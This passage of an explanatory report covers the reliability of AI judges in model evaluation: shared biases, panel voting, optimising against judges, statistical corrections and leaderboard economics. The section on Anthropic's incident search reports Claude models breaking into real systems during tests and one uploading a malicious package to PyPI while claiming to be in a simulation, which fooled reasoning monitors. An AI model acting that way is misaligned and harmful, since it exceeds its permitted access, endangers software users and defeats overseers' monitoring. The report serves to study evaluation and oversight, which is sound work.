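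A safer procedure is to have the judge make its own decision without seeing the system's decision, and then compare the two. In the same study, models usually did this well when the names were distinctive, but often did it poorly when the names were nearly identical.

### Judges weaker than the models they grade

A judge can ignore order, length and labels and still be wrong because it can't do the task. Suppose a judge solves each problem itself and accepts only answers that match its own. It gets 60% of the problems right, and the model it is grading gets 80% right. If their errors are independent and their wrong answers never match, the judge accepts

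0.6 × 0.8 = 48%

of the model's answers. But it would accept every answer from an exact copy of itself, which is right only 60% of the time. The weaker model wins by 52 points because the judge shares its mistakes.

Real judges make less extreme errors of the same kind. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine judges to mark answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, however, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama 3.1 70B got 51%.

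Giving the judge a reference answer can fix much of this problem, as it did when GPT-4 graded maths answers. But a reference the judge wrote itself may also be wrong. An expert's answer is better, provided the expert is right and the judge can recognise a correct answer that is worded differently.

A developer can check code by running it against a set of tests, so the verdict doesn't depend on the judge's programming ability. Roytburg and colleagues used such tests to decide which code was correct, and compared maths answers with the known results. But tests check only what someone thought to include, so a program can pass them all and still leak passwords.

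Neither method helps much when there are many acceptable answers and no test for quality, as with a condolence letter or a business plan. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no statistical correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

### Similar models and preference leakage

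AI judges favour their own answers, and Goel and colleagues found that they also favour models that resemble them. So it isn't enough to choose a judge that isn't one of the models being compared, as many developers do to prevent self-preference.

The statistic used to measure resemblance between two models is similar to Cohen's kappa. It measures how much more often the models give the same answer than their accuracies alone would predict. It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and takes into account the probability each model gave each option.

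Each of the nine judges Goel and colleagues tested gave higher scores to models that resembled it. Part of this was deserved, since accurate models tend to resemble each other. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between resemblance and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The effect tended to be larger for smaller judges. More capable models also made more similar mistakes, so finding a truly different judge may become harder as models improve.

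A judge may also favour a model that was trained on the judge's own writing. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, because this costs less than paying people to write it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favour the model trained on this text whether the judge is the model that wrote the text, a descendant of that model, or another model from the same family.

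For example, a company might train its support assistant on 50,000 replies written by model X, then use model X to compare the assistant with a competitor's. Model X may favor the company's assistant because it has learned to write like model X. Checking that the judge and the assistant have different names wouldn't reveal this, and a buyer usually can't find out what data a model was trained on. *Preference Leakage* concludes that this bias is harder to detect than previously known biases.

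### How much do panels help?

Another common remedy is to have several models vote. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%.

If each judge is right 80% of the time and they all make mistakes on the same items, their majority vote is also right only 80% of the time, no matter how many such judges are added.

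Kohli tested where real judges fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets, and Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. For MNLI and SNLI, the models labeled whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations.

Statisticians can convert the overlap in the judges' errors into a number of independent votes. If there are k judges and the average correlation between their errors is r, the effective number of votes is

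k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The correlation between judges on MNLI was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

| Dataset | Effective votes from nine judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
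| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the estimate for independent judges.

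These results are not as bad as they look. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, and nobody can know which judge is best without human labels. The average judge's accuracy on MNLI was about 67.5%, so the panel, at 72%, did better than a judge picked at random would on average. Kohli also deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions.

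Other studies also found that panels add little independent evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and that judges still shared errors when they differed in model family, prompt style or training seed. Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of LLMBar comparisons when it voted once and 48.2% when they took the majority of five votes.

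A panel of judges reduces the effect of self-preference, because each judge favours a different model. If one of eight judges ranks its own answer three places too high, the answer's average rank changes by only about 0.4 places. But averaging doesn't reduce a mistake that all eight judges make.

### Optimising against a judge

A judge that agrees well with people on ordinary answers can become unreliable when a developer uses its scores to choose answers. Suppose a judge gives full marks to any answer that cites an invented source, and 1% of a model's answers do this. In a random sample, the flaw affects one verdict in a hundred. Now the developer generates 100 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of them cites an invented source is

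1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Users would therefore get an invented source in nearly two thirds of the answers. With 300 answers to choose from, the figure would be 95%. This happens with the same judge and the same model, because the developer is now searching for the cases in which the judge is wrong.

Training a model on a judge's scores builds the judge's faults into the model. If the judge overrates invented sources, the model will tend to invent more of them with each update. A reward signal with a similar fault produced OpenAI's goblins. Outputs with no useful content have also scored well on automatic leaderboards.

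Developers can exploit a judge's errors without meaning to. If a team tries 40 system prompts and releases the one with the highest judge score, it is selecting partly for those errors. As with thumbs-up ratings, a higher score may reflect better answers or only a flaw in the judge. The team also can't rely on its earlier measurement of how well the judge agrees with people, because the selected answers are no longer typical of those it checked.

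People need to label a fresh sample of the answers that the optimisation produced. Using a second AI judge that played no part in the selection is cheaper, but it won't reveal any bias the two judges share. In the example, if both judges overrate answers with invented sources, both scores will rise.

### How do human graders compare?

Human judges have many of the same biases. Some of Arena's voters favoured the answer on the left, and Scale AI's users preferred long answers and even slow ones. Goel and colleagues compare their finding with evidence that human interviewers prefer candidates who resemble them. Yagubyan cites earlier research in which people evaluating generated text were inconsistent in about 20% of comparisons.

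On one set of technical questions, the best judge that Yang and colleagues tested agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.62 against 0.56). On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, people agreed with one another much more than the judge agreed with them (0.92 against 0.75).

A model's biases are also easier to test and correct than a person's. A person who compares the same two answers again in the opposite order may remember their first choice, but a model can make each comparison with no memory of the other. A developer can repeat the test on thousands of pairs, pad the answers or hide the labels, and measure the effect of each change.

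The usual remedies don't remove every bias. A rubric can direct a judge to a missing fact, but it barely reduced self-preference in the medical study, from 1.26 places to 1.22. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Pombal and colleagues also found that judges with rubrics still favoured models from their own family.

Different people's mistakes also overlap less than those of AI judges. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes, while the corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.79. Each person also grades only a small share of the answers, whereas one popular model may grade all of them, in many companies' tests at once. Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found OpenAI's models to be the most common judges in medical studies. In their own experiment, the two judges with the strongest self-preference were both from OpenAI.

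## How can the errors of an AI judge be measured and corrected?

A developer who can't remove an AI judge's biases can still measure how often it is wrong and adjust its totals accordingly. Epidemiologists have long done this with screening tests, which miss some sick people and wrongly flag some healthy ones. If they know how often a test makes each mistake, they can estimate how common the disease is.

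### Working back from the observed pass rate

A judge that passes or fails answers can make two kinds of mistake, so a developer needs two numbers to describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. To estimate them, people label a sample of answers and the judge grades the same sample. If the judge passes 90 of the 100 answers that people call good and fails 40 of the 50 that they call bad, its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.8.

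The judge's pass rate includes good answers that it rightly passes and bad answers that it wrongly passes:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If this judge passes 76% of a model's answers, the true rate is

(0.76 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.56 / 0.7 = 80%.

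Counting answers confirms the result. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are good and the judge passes 720 of them. It also passes 40 of the 200 bad ones, so it passes 760 in total.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula for disease screening in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The 2025 paper also shows when an uncorrected pass rate will be too high or too low. With the judge above, it is too high for any model whose true rate is below two thirds and too low for any model whose true rate is above that. Uncorrected pass rates also understate the differences between models. A true gain of 10 points raises the uncorrected rate by only 7, because the formula's denominator is 0.7.

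That denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often. Judges can have high sensitivity and still be poor. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, 14 models checked feedback that models had written on 366 faulty Python programs. Most of the judges accepted nearly all the feedback, whether or not it was correct.

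The corrected rate also has a margin of error, because sensitivity and specificity are estimates. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. This example is unusually easy because the judge has a specificity of 0.7 and passes 30% of answers, so the corrected rate is exactly zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same judge passed 50% of answers, their formula would require nearly 900 labels, split evenly between good and bad answers.

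### One correction for two models

Call the model with the true rate of 80% model A. Model B is slightly worse, with 78% good answers, but its bad answers are harder to spot. The judge passes 35% of them, compared with 20% of model A's. Model B's pass rate is

0.78 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.35 = 77.9%,

so it overtakes model A, which has 76%.

Correcting both models with the error rates measured on model A increases model B's false lead from 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points. Model B's corrected rate becomes (0.779 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 82.7%. The formula gives the right rate, 78%, only with the judge's specificity on model B, which is 0.65.

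A high rate of agreement with people doesn't rule this out, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If a judge agrees with people on 85% of each model's answers, its pass rate could be 15 points too high for one model and 15 points too low for another. The judge would be certain to rank the two models correctly only if their true pass rates differed by more than 30 points. Real judges usually do better than that, but a developer can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether a particular judge does.

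### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the judge's average directly, without assuming anything about its error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for combining a small set of real measurements with a large set of machine predictions. For an AI judge it has three steps:

1. The judge grades a large number of the model's answers.
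2. People label a small random sample of the same kind of answers, and the judge grades that sample too.
3. The developer takes the judge's average from the large set and adds the average difference between people and the judge in the small sample.

Suppose the judge passes 76% of 100,000 answers. In a labelled sample of 200, people pass 162 (81%) and the judge passes 154 (77%). The judge is 4 percentage points too strict in the sample, so the corrected estimate of the overall pass rate is 76% + 4% = 80%.

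The developer can also start from the human labels and use the judge to adjust them:

estimate = 81% + w × (76% − 77%).

Setting w = 1 gives the same 80%, and setting w = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best weight depends on how closely those verdicts follow people's. It is about 0.61 for this judge, which gives 80.4%, and zero for a useless judge. In large samples, then, a bad judge given its best weight can't make the estimate worse than one based on the human labels alone.

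If the number of judged answers is unlimited and the weight is the best one, the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of

1 / (1 − correlation²),

where the correlation is between the judge's verdicts and people's. A correlation of 0.7 gives 1 / (1 − 0.49), or about 2, so 100 labels do the work of 200. A correlation of 0.5 gives only 1.3, and one of 0.9 gives 5.3.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the precision of each method. The table applies them to model A and its judge, assuming 200 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited judged answers.

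| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, w = 1 | ±4.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best w | ±4.2 points |

In this case the sensitivity and specificity formula does worse than having no judge. It uses the labels only to estimate how often the judge errs, and leaves out the direct evidence that people called about 80% of the sample good. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the formula in large samples.

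Ignoring that evidence is sometimes an advantage. Suppose the 200 labelled answers came from harder questions, and only half of them were good. With the same error rates, the judge would pass 55% of them, 5 points too many. Prediction-powered inference would then subtract 5 points from 76% and report 71%, while the sensitivity and specificity formula would still give 80%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason. But the formula is reliable only if the judge makes each mistake equally often on both sets, and harder questions might well change the error rates. Labelling a random sample of the model's own current answers avoids the problem for either method.

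The labels used for the correction must also not have been used to develop the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the method is valid only if the predictions don't depend on the data used for the correction. A developer who rewrites a judge's instructions until it matches 200 labels therefore needs a new set of labels to correct its scores.

Neither method requires a list of the judge's biases. Correcting directly for one known bias can backfire, as style control can on Arena. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports an attempt to remove the effect of length from a judge's verdicts on machine-written summaries. People had tended to rate the longer summaries higher, so the correction removed useful information. In a test with only 20 articles, the judge's success at finding the best summaries fell from 0.52 to 0.43.

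### How the corrections did on a real test

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested these methods by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions with known answers from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Maths | Biology |
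|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Formula, one set of error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Formula, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Gemma was the better model in biology, but the raw scores put it well behind Qwen, and the shared correction put it even further behind. Neither interval comes close to the true difference. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error by about 11, so the interval with separate error rates is too wide to be useful.

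Prediction-powered inference ranked the right model first in biology but overestimated its lead. Fiedler got similar results with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, and with twice as many labels. These estimates probably used many of the same labelled questions, so they may reflect one unlucky sample.

Fiedler recommends checking J separately for each model before sharing a correction between them. If the values clearly differ, as they did in biology, the shared correction isn't safe. Even if they don't, it may still mislead. In maths, the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction made one of two practically equal models look clearly better. The check also requires labels for every model, so sharing a correction saves much less labelling.

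### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues asked how much any correction could save when the judge is no better than the model it grades. This is the usual situation for a new model that outperforms existing ones. Their proof makes these assumptions:

- Every answer is either good or bad, and the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict.
- People label a random sample, and the judge can grade any number of further answers.
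- The method must be right on average, and it can't use knowledge about particular questions.
- The judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are.

Under the first three assumptions, no method beats prediction-powered inference with the best weight, so the saving can't exceed 1 / (1 − correlation²). Under the last assumption, the squared correlation is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision.

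For example, if a model and its judge are each right 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers, 100 are bad and the judge makes 100 mistakes. In the best case for the developer, the judge fails all 100 bad answers and wrongly fails 100 good ones. Every answer it passes is then good, but half of the answers it fails are good too, and only people can tell which. The squared correlation is 0.44 and the saving is a factor of 1.8.

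Any other arrangement of the 100 mistakes is worse. If the judge wrongly passes 50 bad answers and wrongly fails 50 good ones, the factor is about 1.25. If it passes everything, it saves nothing, even though it still makes only 100 mistakes. The agreement rate is 90% in all three cases.

Using a judge that is somewhat better than the model doesn't increase the saving much either. The judge in the earlier example grades 88% of model A's answers correctly, while model A is right 80% of the time, yet the saving is only a factor of 1.75. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, the savings with GPT-4 as the judge came close to a factor of two in some cases but never reached it. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no raised the savings slightly.

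The limit is less strict when judging is much easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle cut the labels needed by a factor of four, and one that makes a tenth as many could cut them by a factor of 20. A reference answer or a set of software tests can sometimes make a judge that accurate.

Developers can also avoid the limit by reusing labels across models, because the proof counts the labels needed for one model. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, labels for the feedback from five models, which took about 200 hours of work, were enough to build a correction with a maximum error of 1.2 percentage points, about half the error of the best panel of judges. The correction assumes that what people learned about the judges from those five models also applies to others, and Fiedler's biology results show how badly that kind of assumption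 can fail. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a method that can allow the judge's error rates to differ between kinds of output.

### Rare failures in logs

A judge that works well for pass rates can be nearly useless for counting rare failures. Suppose 100,000 turns of conversation contain 10 cases in which an assistant encouraged someone to do something dangerous. The judge catches 90% of real cases and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless turns. It flags

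0.9 × 10 + 0.001 × 99,990 ≈ 9 + 100 = 109 turns,

of which only 9 are real. A developer who reported the flags as failures would exaggerate the problem elevenfold. Overall accuracy hides this completely, since the judge is right 99.9% of the time.

In principle the correction formula still works, and turns 109 flags back into 10 cases. But the developer would have to know the false alarm rate very precisely. If it was 0.11% rather than 0.10%, the judge would flag 119 turns and the formula would give 21 cases. To measure a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 100,000 harmless turns, as many as there are in the whole log.

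The same difficulty affects OpenAI's deployment simulation, in which some behaviours had rates of only one or two per 100,000 replies. At those rates, one false alarm per 100,000 replies could account for half of a forecast.

Reading all 109 flagged turns is much less work. One person can do it in an hour or two and confirm 9 real cases, but won't find the tenth, which is among the 99,891 turns that the judge didn't flag. A random sample of 1,000 of those would miss it 99 times out of 100, and finding nothing in such a sample would still be compatible with about 300 missed cases in the log. The developer therefore knows that the log contains at least 9 real cases, but has no useful upper limit.

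### Anthropic's search for security incidents

In 2026 Anthropic had to find out how often its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that it had no internet access in the tests, but a setup mistake had left some of them connected. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July.

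The company had used an agent to find those transcripts quickly, and the agent missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August while gathering transcripts for METR, scanned them, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A more accurate judge would not have changed the original count, because it would never have received those transcripts.

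Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. In the second, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others at least as severe.

Finding all four incidents again is useful evidence of the search's sensitivity, but four is a small sample. If the search caught only half of such incidents, it would still have a one in 16 chance of catching all four. The company also designed the search after learning about these incidents, so it may be better at finding similar ones than different ones.

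A monitor's sensitivity can also depend on what the monitored model writes. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning. They caught the other incidents but would have missed this one, because they treated the claim that nothing was real as true.

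### Why the labels have to be renewed

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a judge performs on particular answers under a particular standard. The answers or the standard can change after the developer measures the judge, so the labels used to measure it can go out of date.

Suppose model A's true pass rate stays at 80%, but an update to the judge lowers its sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.85. The judge's pass rate falls from 76% to 72%, and a developer still using the old correction would estimate the true rate at 74%, a drop of 6 points even though the model hasn't changed.

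Developers can check for this by keeping a fixed set of labelled answers and running the judge on it regularly. If its verdicts on those answers change, the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a statistical test of whether the judge or the system it grades caused a change in scores. After replacing a judge, a developer can also run the new one on the same labelled answers to measure its error rates without collecting more human labels.

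A newer or larger judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang and colleagues ran 18 tests comparing judges from one size or release to the next, and only two showed a statistically clear improvement in accuracy. Both were from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. On PandaLM, Qwen3 32B was no more accurate than Qwen3 1.7B (77% against 78%).

Even small changes to a judge's prompt can affect its grades. Developers often include a few graded examples in the prompt to show the judge what they want. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that the mix of "accept" and "reject" labels in those examples could raise a judge's pass rate but not lower it. Balancing the examples removed this effect, though the judge still made mistakes on individual answers. The experiment covered only one judge grading one model. The paper recommends checking the judge against people again for each new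 kind of data.

The developer needs new human labels for new models and new traffic. If a new model's mistakes are harder to detect, the judge's specificity falls, as with model B. If users begin to upload contracts instead of asking about recipes, the developer can learn little from the recipe labels about how well the judge grades contract advice.

People's own standards change too, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) called "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they often discover their criteria by grading. Someone labelling support chats may decide after the fiftieth that an answer without a link to the refund form is incomplete, which makes some earlier labels wrong. Criteria can also change for outside reasons. If the shoe shop in the earlier example began to accept worn shoes, "Yes, you can return them within 30 days" would become correct, and a judge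 that still matched the old label would be wrong.

Renewing labels is hardest when they come from experts. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on business decisions, warns that its organisers will lose access to the original experts over time and that a new group would produce different numbers. If the new experts also grade some of the old answers, the developer can at least see how much of any change in the numbers comes from the graders.

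### Which individual verdicts can a developer trust?

All of these corrections apply to averages, so a developer can't use them to identify which of the judge's verdicts are wrong. This matters if the developer wants to fix particular answers or send doubtful cases to a person.

Several methods from 2026 look for doubtful verdicts without using human labels. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, calculate a risk score for each decision by a panel of judges. It combines three warning signs:

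- **Uncertainty:** the panel as a whole doesn't clearly favour either answer.
- **Mismatch:** a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' verdicts would predict, or the judge is itself unsure.
- **Sensitivity to conditions:** the verdict shifts when the answers swap places or the instructions change.

Each sign becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, based on how unusual it is among other items. If the percentiles are u, m and s, the risk score is

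1 − [(1 − u)(1 − m)(1 − s)]^(1/3).

A verdict with percentiles of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 scores about 0.62, while a simple average would give 0.47. One strong warning sign therefore counts for more than it would in an average.

The table shows how often the panel's majority was wrong across all decisions, and in the half that each method rated safest.

| Test | All decisions | Safest half, new score | Safest half, best of four simpler measures |
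|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% |

Sorting the decisions by risk is useful. On Chatbot Arena votes, the panel was wrong about 49% of the time in the riskier half, which is close to chance. But simpler measures achieve most of the improvement. The score also only ranks verdicts, so people still have to label some of them to find out whether the error rate in the safest half is 6% or 24%.

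Similar checks can help a developer choose a judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges of a model that coaches dental hygiene students. It checked for missing scores, disagreement with larger commercial judges, favouritism towards related models, and conclusions that depended on the choice of judge. The checks revealed that some answers had been cut short and that one judge had flagged invented facts where no other judge did. No dental expert had graded the answers, so these checks can rule out a bad judge but can't show that a judge is good.

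Risk scores can also help developers decide which answers people should label, but the labelled sample is then no longer random. Labelling only the riskier half of the Chatbot Arena decisions would put the panel's error rate at 49% instead of 34%. To correct for this, the developer has to record each item's chance of selection and give more weight to the kinds of items that people rarely labelled. The same problem arises when a site chooses its next comparison based on earlier votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to rankings of this kind.

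## Why do convenient evaluations stay in use when their faults are known?

Researchers knew by 2023 that the order of two answers could change an AI judge's verdict, and epidemiologists had known since at least 1978 how to correct the results of a faulty test. Yet developers still rely on AI judges, public votes and ageing benchmarks. Part of the explanation is well documented, mainly in companies' own accounts of their revenue and audits. The rest is inference about who would pay for a better test and who benefits from the current one.

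### What a verdict costs

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 comparisons between two models' answers. An expert takes five minutes over each and earns $50 an hour, while an AI judge reads 3,000 tokens at $5 per million. The two bills are

10,000 × 5 minutes × $50 an hour ≈ $41,700

10,000 × 3,000 tokens × $5 per million tokens = $150.

These assumed prices are close to real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens in April 2026. The assumed hourly rate is somewhat low. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, reports in its note *Free user votes replace paid raters* that the recruiter Mercor finds doctors, lawyers and PhDs for AI developers at $50 to $100 an hour. At $100, the experts would cost about $83,000. Ten of them would need two working weeks, while the judge could finish the day it started.

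A careful developer would spend more than $150. If the judge also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each pair, at $25 per million tokens, the bill rises to $400. Judging every pair in both orders doubles that to $800, which is still about 2% of what the experts would charge.

But 10,000 verdicts from a judge are less informative than 10,000 from experts. If the judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.7 with people's, adding them to 200 human labels gives about the precision of 400 labels. Another 200 labels at five minutes each would cost about $830. For a developer who only wants an accurate average, the judge therefore saves less than $700, rather than $41,500.

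The 200 labels also cost more than five times as much as the judge, and each new model needs its own set. For ten models, the judge would cost $1,500 and the labels about $8,300. A team that skips the labels saves most of its budget and still gets a score for every model. This saving probably explains some of the uncorrected scores that developers report, although that is inferred from prices and developers have not admitted it.

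Software does many routine checks that nobody would pay a person to do. YesPress' *Confident AI wants to be the Pytest for large language models* (2026), a promotional profile, reports that developers run about 2 million evaluations a day with DeepEval, the company's free testing software. At five minutes each, the same work would take nearly 21,000 full-time workers. Many of these checks are presumably trivial, and most would realistically not be done if they weren't automated.

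Public votes are cheaper still for whoever collects them. Arena's visitors use the models for free and vote without pay. Arena says they had cast more than 82 million votes by June 2026. At a minute per vote and $50 an hour, those votes would cost about $68 million, though most voters are not experts and a developer wouldn't pay them expert rates.

### A new judge breaks the record

A company that has used the same test for two years can see whether its assistant has improved. If it replaces the test, the old and new scores may not be comparable, even if the new test is better.

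Yang and colleagues measured how much verdicts change when different models judge the same answers. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, Qwen3-1.7B picked the right answer 46.3% of the time, Qwen3-32B 67.8% and GLM-5.1 90.0%. Qwen3-1.7B and GLM-5.1 must therefore have given different verdicts on at least 43.7% of the comparisons.

Even a company willing to switch may not know which judge to choose. GLM-5.1 was the best judge on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on the broader PandaLM comparisons, and mimo-v2-pro on a sample of Arena votes. On a set of technical questions, Qwen3-32B matched the human grade less often than the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B (53.0% against 59.5%), though with 200 questions the difference may be due to chance.

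The software that processes a judge's verdicts can also change the scores. In one of the team's experiments, pairs of judges debated for up to three rounds, and accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final decision. But when the program couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded "A". The team hadn't kept the judges' full replies, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the debate rather than from unreadable first-round verdicts. Yang and colleagues now recommend reporting how many verdicts the software could read and what it did with the others.

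A company that has saved its models' answers can regrade them with a new AI judge, so comparability with past scores is a weak reason to keep the old one. Suppose the old judge passed 74% of answers in March and the new one passes 71% in April, so the assistant seems to have got worse. If the new judge passes only 68% of the March answers, the assistant has more likely improved by about 3 points. Regrading a year of monthly batches of 10,000 answers each would cost $1,800 at the assumed price, while experts would charge $500,000.

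The need to compare new models with older ones is a good reason to keep an old benchmark. A new benchmark requires new answers from the older models, and companies may have withdrawn some of them. It also makes comparisons with competitors harder, because a developer has to run a rival's model instead of quoting its published score, as it could with a popular benchmark.

Scores under the same benchmark name may not be comparable either, because the problems and the software used to run them can differ. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that in February 2026 it significantly upgraded its scaffold, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. Epoch also uses only 484 of the 500 problems, the ones it has validated on its own systems.

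### Developers pay the company that ranks them

A high rank is free advertising, so developers have a reason to favour tests that the public already recognises. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, describes SWE-bench as a benchmark that AI companies "love to list in their model releases". Meta's experimental Maverick showed how much effort a company may put into doing well on Arena.

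Arena has commercial reasons to keep its ranking important. When its researchers founded a company, Arena admitted that it hadn't fully worked out a business model but knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations. In September 2025, it began selling developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users. In a press release, LMArena (2026), as the company was then called, named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the firms it works with, and all three appear in its rankings.

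| Date | Arena's annualised revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Over $30 million | $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | $100 million | |
| October 2026 | | $3.1 billion |

An annualised figure scales up a short period's revenue to a full year, so $100 million means roughly $8 million a month. It isn't a forecast. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reports that the chief executive acknowledged that customers pay for what they use and that the revenue isn't recurring. Sacra infers from the rapid growth that a few large customers supplied most of the revenue at first. The October valuation comes from IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*, a Chinese news report on a new $200 million investment.

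Arena's main defence is that bias would harm its business. Developers pay for its analysis because people trust its votes, and favouring a customer would destroy that trust, as Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* argues in detail. Arena also publishes its method. After its first big investment, LMArena promised that it would "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space". TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), which summarises an interview with Arena's chief executive, adds that tens of millions of votes make it hard to tailor a model to the test.

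The argument from reputation is a good reason to doubt that Arena engages in crude favouritism. If it added 30 points to a customer's score, outsiders with access to enough of the votes could recalculate the ranking and notice. The argument is less reassuring about things outsiders can't see, such as how many variants a developer tested privately, which was the main complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. If a few customers do supply most of the revenue, Arena also has a reason to avoid offending any of them.

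A customer can also gain an advantage without favouritism. According to the January press release, the three named companies use Arena's evaluations to improve their models for "user preferences". They are therefore paying to learn the tastes of the same community of voters that determines their rank. A large number of votes reduces luck but doesn't prevent this, because a model tuned to the voters' taste will win a larger share however many people vote. As with private testing, this helps the customer's users only if they share the voters' taste.

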